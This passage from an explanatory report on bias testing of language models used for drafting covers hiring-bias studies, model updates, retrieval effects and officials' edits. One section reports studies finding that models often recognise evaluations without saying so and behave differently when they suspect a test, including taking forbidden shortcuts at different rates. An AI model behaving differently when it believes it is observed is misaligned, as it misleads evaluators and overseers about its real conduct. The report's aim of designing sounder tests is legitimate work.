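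*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) found that a model's bias without context did not predict how it would respond to added context. This is consistent with Usman's high correlation, because Usman's short test used fewer posts of the same kind as the full test, while the bias tests left out the context altogether. A ministry's short test is therefore more likely to be informative if it uses a few of the ministry's own papers instead of a one-line request.

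The result can also depend on which outcome is tested. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models were more likely to hire a candidate with a woman's name than one with a man's name and the same résumé, but they recommended lower pay for her. An employer who tested only the hiring decision would have missed the difference in pay.

### When the model recognises the test

Recent models can often distinguish a test from real use. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed any suspicion of being tested in only 2.3% of interactions. Searching a model's reasoning for the word "test" can therefore miss most cases in which the model recognizes one.

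Anthropic also looks inside its models' calculations for signs that they suspect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of the transcripts received a score that means the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or by how much.

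Models can behave worse when they suspect a test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real sessions with Codex. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real sessions.

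The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered most. They succeeded in 61.3% of the runs in which they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, compared with 22.8% of those in which they guessed it was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen matched the test cases to real ones only roughly, so part of the gap may come from differences between the tasks.

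A more direct method is to tell the model it is in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tries this in an environment designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. An unrelated line of the same length would have been a useful baseline.

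The evidence is mixed for other models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which inserting or removing statements of suspicion had at most small effects on open models' answers. The effect of recognizing a test probably depends on the model and the task.

### How recognition distorts a comparison

A counterfactual test can understate an effect when the model recognises that it is being tested, even if it recognises both prompts equally often. Suppose a model that doesn't recognise the test writes exemptions in 45% of drafts about its developer and 30% of drafts about the rival, but writes them in 30% of both when it does. If it recognises the test in 40% of runs, the rate for the developer falls to 0.6 × 45% + 0.4 × 30% = 39%, while the rate for the rival stays at 30%. The measured effect is then 9 points instead of 15.

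An odd edit can cause a worse problem by making only one prompt look like a test. Suppose the firm's name has no influence, and the model writes exemptions in 45% of drafts when it treats the memo as real and in 25% when it treats it as a possible test. It treats the original memo as a possible test in 10% of runs but the altered one in 60%, because the altered memo calls an unknown start-up the largest firm in the market. The exemption rates would then be 43% for the original memo and 33% for the altered one. The tester would attribute the ten-point difference to the firm's name, when it actually arose because the altered memo looked more like a test.

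To make a test harder to distinguish from real use, the tester should start from real requests, keep their typos and attachments, and change as little as possible. Ideally, half the memos originally name the developer and half the rival, and the tester swaps the names in both directions so that any traces of editing occur equally often with each name. Running the test in the ministry's own drafting tool, with its usual settings, removes other clues that it is a test.

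According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that models can recognise even replays of real conversations as tests if the simulated tools give inconsistent answers. A request that includes all its documents and needs no tools avoids that particular clue.

The tester can also check how conspicuous the edits are by mixing edited and untouched memos and asking the model, in separate sessions, which ones look artificial. If it picks the edited memos no more often than the untouched ones, the edits probably aren't revealing the test. Another check is to add a sentence to both prompts saying that this is a test. If the effect of the firm's name shrinks, the model is probably more careful when it suspects a test, and the original test may have underestimated the effect in real use.

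Discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test is a poor solution. In the remaining runs, the model may still respond as though it is being tested, and the runs for the two prompts may no longer be comparable. None of these precautions would reveal favouritism that appears only under rare conditions.

### A new model, system prompt or set of documents

A result can become outdated when the provider replaces the model. Gao and colleagues ran the same test on 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. These are their results for three OpenAI models, where a positive gap favours white candidates:

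| Model | Release | Gap in callbacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 points |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | −0.61 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | −0.14 points, not significant |

Favouring Black candidates to correct for GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias would have made GPT-4o mini's bias worse if an employer had applied the same correction to it. A model's size matters as well as its age. Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black candidates by 3.01 points, while the larger Llama 3.3 70B, released a few months later, showed no significant gap.

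The study can't show a general trend since 2023, because it included only one model from that year. Gao and colleagues also switched off GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning. Reasoning changed Karvonen and Marks's results, so an employer who leaves it on needs a separate test.

The same model can also behave differently in different products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the two products share one model but have different safeguards. It also reports that the safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. A tester who sends prompts directly to a model is therefore testing a somewhat different system from the one an official uses through an app.

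Many drafting tools also use a search program to choose documents for the model. In another of Usman's experiments, Llama 3.2 3B recommended a remote-first policy in all 50 runs after reading a balanced selection of posts. When the selection leaned toward office work, it recommended a hybrid policy in 34 of 50 runs. Changing only the order of the posts had little effect. Warning several models that the selection might be one-sided didn't reliably help.

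If the ministry's tool searches for documents related to the memo, the tester has to change the firm's name before the search. The search may return the rival's lawsuits but the developer's safety policies, and the model could then write different clauses even if it treated both firms alike. A tester who changes the name after the search would miss this effect.

Usman advises repeating the test after any change to the model, the prompt or the surrounding software. The ministry can make this easier by keeping its memos, edits and outcome measures from the first test. It should also record the version of everything involved, so that people know which system a result applies to.

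Detecting a change in bias from the old model to the new one takes more runs than detecting bias in the new model, because a change in the effect is an interaction. The ministry usually needs to know only whether the new model is biased, so it can test that model alone.

### What survives editing

Officials may delete an exemption that the model added or insert one that it left out. Few studies measure how much of an effect remains after such edits. Rickman's care summaries, Axon's police reports and the reference letters were all unedited drafts when the researchers compared them.

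A simple calculation shows what such a study would need to find out. Let k be the chance that an official keeps an exemption that is in the draft, and a the chance that an official adds one to a draft without it. If both are the same whichever firm the memo names, then

effect in the final text = (k − a) × effect in the draft

Suppose officials keep 80% of the exemptions in drafts and add one to 10% of the drafts that lack one. A 15-point effect in the drafts then becomes (0.8 − 0.1) × 15 = 10.5 points in the final clauses. If officials wrote the clause they wanted regardless of the draft, the two rates would be equal and the effect would disappear. If they signed every draft unchanged, the full 15 points would remain.

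The formula fails if the firm's name also influences the officials. They might check a clause more carefully when they know it affects the company that built the drafting model, which could reduce the effect further. Or they might share the model's bias and increase the effect. Officials may also correct unwanted additions more often than omissions, which are harder to notice.

To measure the effect on final texts, the ministry could randomly assign officials a draft from either the original or the altered prompt, with the matching memo, and compare the clauses they approve. With the rates in this example, 80% power would require about 325 edited drafts for each prompt, compared with 160 unedited ones. At half an hour per draft, editing all 650 would take about 325 hours, which may partly explain why such studies are rare.

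A cheaper approach is to save every draft with its final text and use the pairs to estimate k and a. The ministry can then combine these estimates with the effect it measured in unedited drafts. It can't do this with a tool that deletes its drafts, as Axon's Draft One does.

### Which differences are faults

Some differences between drafts are exactly what the user wants. Yang and colleagues say that it is sometimes right for a model to rely on a demographic factor, and that their method measures only whether a model is especially sensitive to one. Somebody who knows the field has to decide what the draft ought to depend on, preferably before seeing the results, because people can easily find a justification afterwards. One way to do this is:

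1. List the facts in the request that could plausibly change.
2. For each fact, write down whether the draft should change, which part of it should change, and in which direction. Give a reason, such as a law, medical evidence or the client's instructions.
3. Have a second expert do the same independently. If they still disagree after discussion, mark the fact as disputed.
4. Set limits. For facts that shouldn't matter, this is the largest acceptable effect. For facts that should, it is the smallest.
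5. Test both kinds of fact with the same model, settings and outcome measures.
6. Report disputed facts separately, without calling the result a fault or a success.

For the ministry's memo, the list might include these entries:

| Change to the memo | Expected change in the clause | Result that counts as a fault |
|---|---|---|
| The law will mostly affect the rival, not the developer | None, apart from the name | The exemption rate changes by more than 3 points |
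| Recent incidents caused deaths, not just lost data | A shorter deadline for reporting | The deadline is shorter in fewer than 80% of drafts |
| The regulator must receive reports within 24 hours | A deadline of at most 24 hours | More than 2% of drafts allow longer |
| Most of the affected firms are small | Disputed | None |

The limits here are invented. A real ministry would have to set its own, based on how much harm a wrong clause could do, and run enough drafts to tell whether an effect is within them.

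Rickman's pair of care summaries, which named the man's illnesses but not the woman's, is an example of wrongful sensitivity. If the model consistently leaves out illnesses because the patient is a woman, it is responding to a fact that should not affect that part of the summary. Changing the patient's sex in the prompt may still justify other differences, such as mentioning a screening programme only for women.

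Wrongful indifference is the opposite fault, where the model ignores a change that should affect its draft. Suppose a care note says that a man can't get out of bed without his wife's help, and the tester adds that she died last week. The summary should now say that he has nobody to help him. If it still lists his wife as his carer, the council may not send anyone. A test that changed only his name or race wouldn't reveal this fault, and a model that ignored most of the note could easily pass it.

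In Usman's experiments, Gemma 4-e4b, a small model from Google, recommended the hybrid policy in all 300 runs with posts, whatever the mix, and in all 50 runs without them. The model may be too rigid, or its consistency may be sensible, since the posts were only short opinions. The tester could check by adding facts that ought to settle the matter, such as that the company's only office has burned down.
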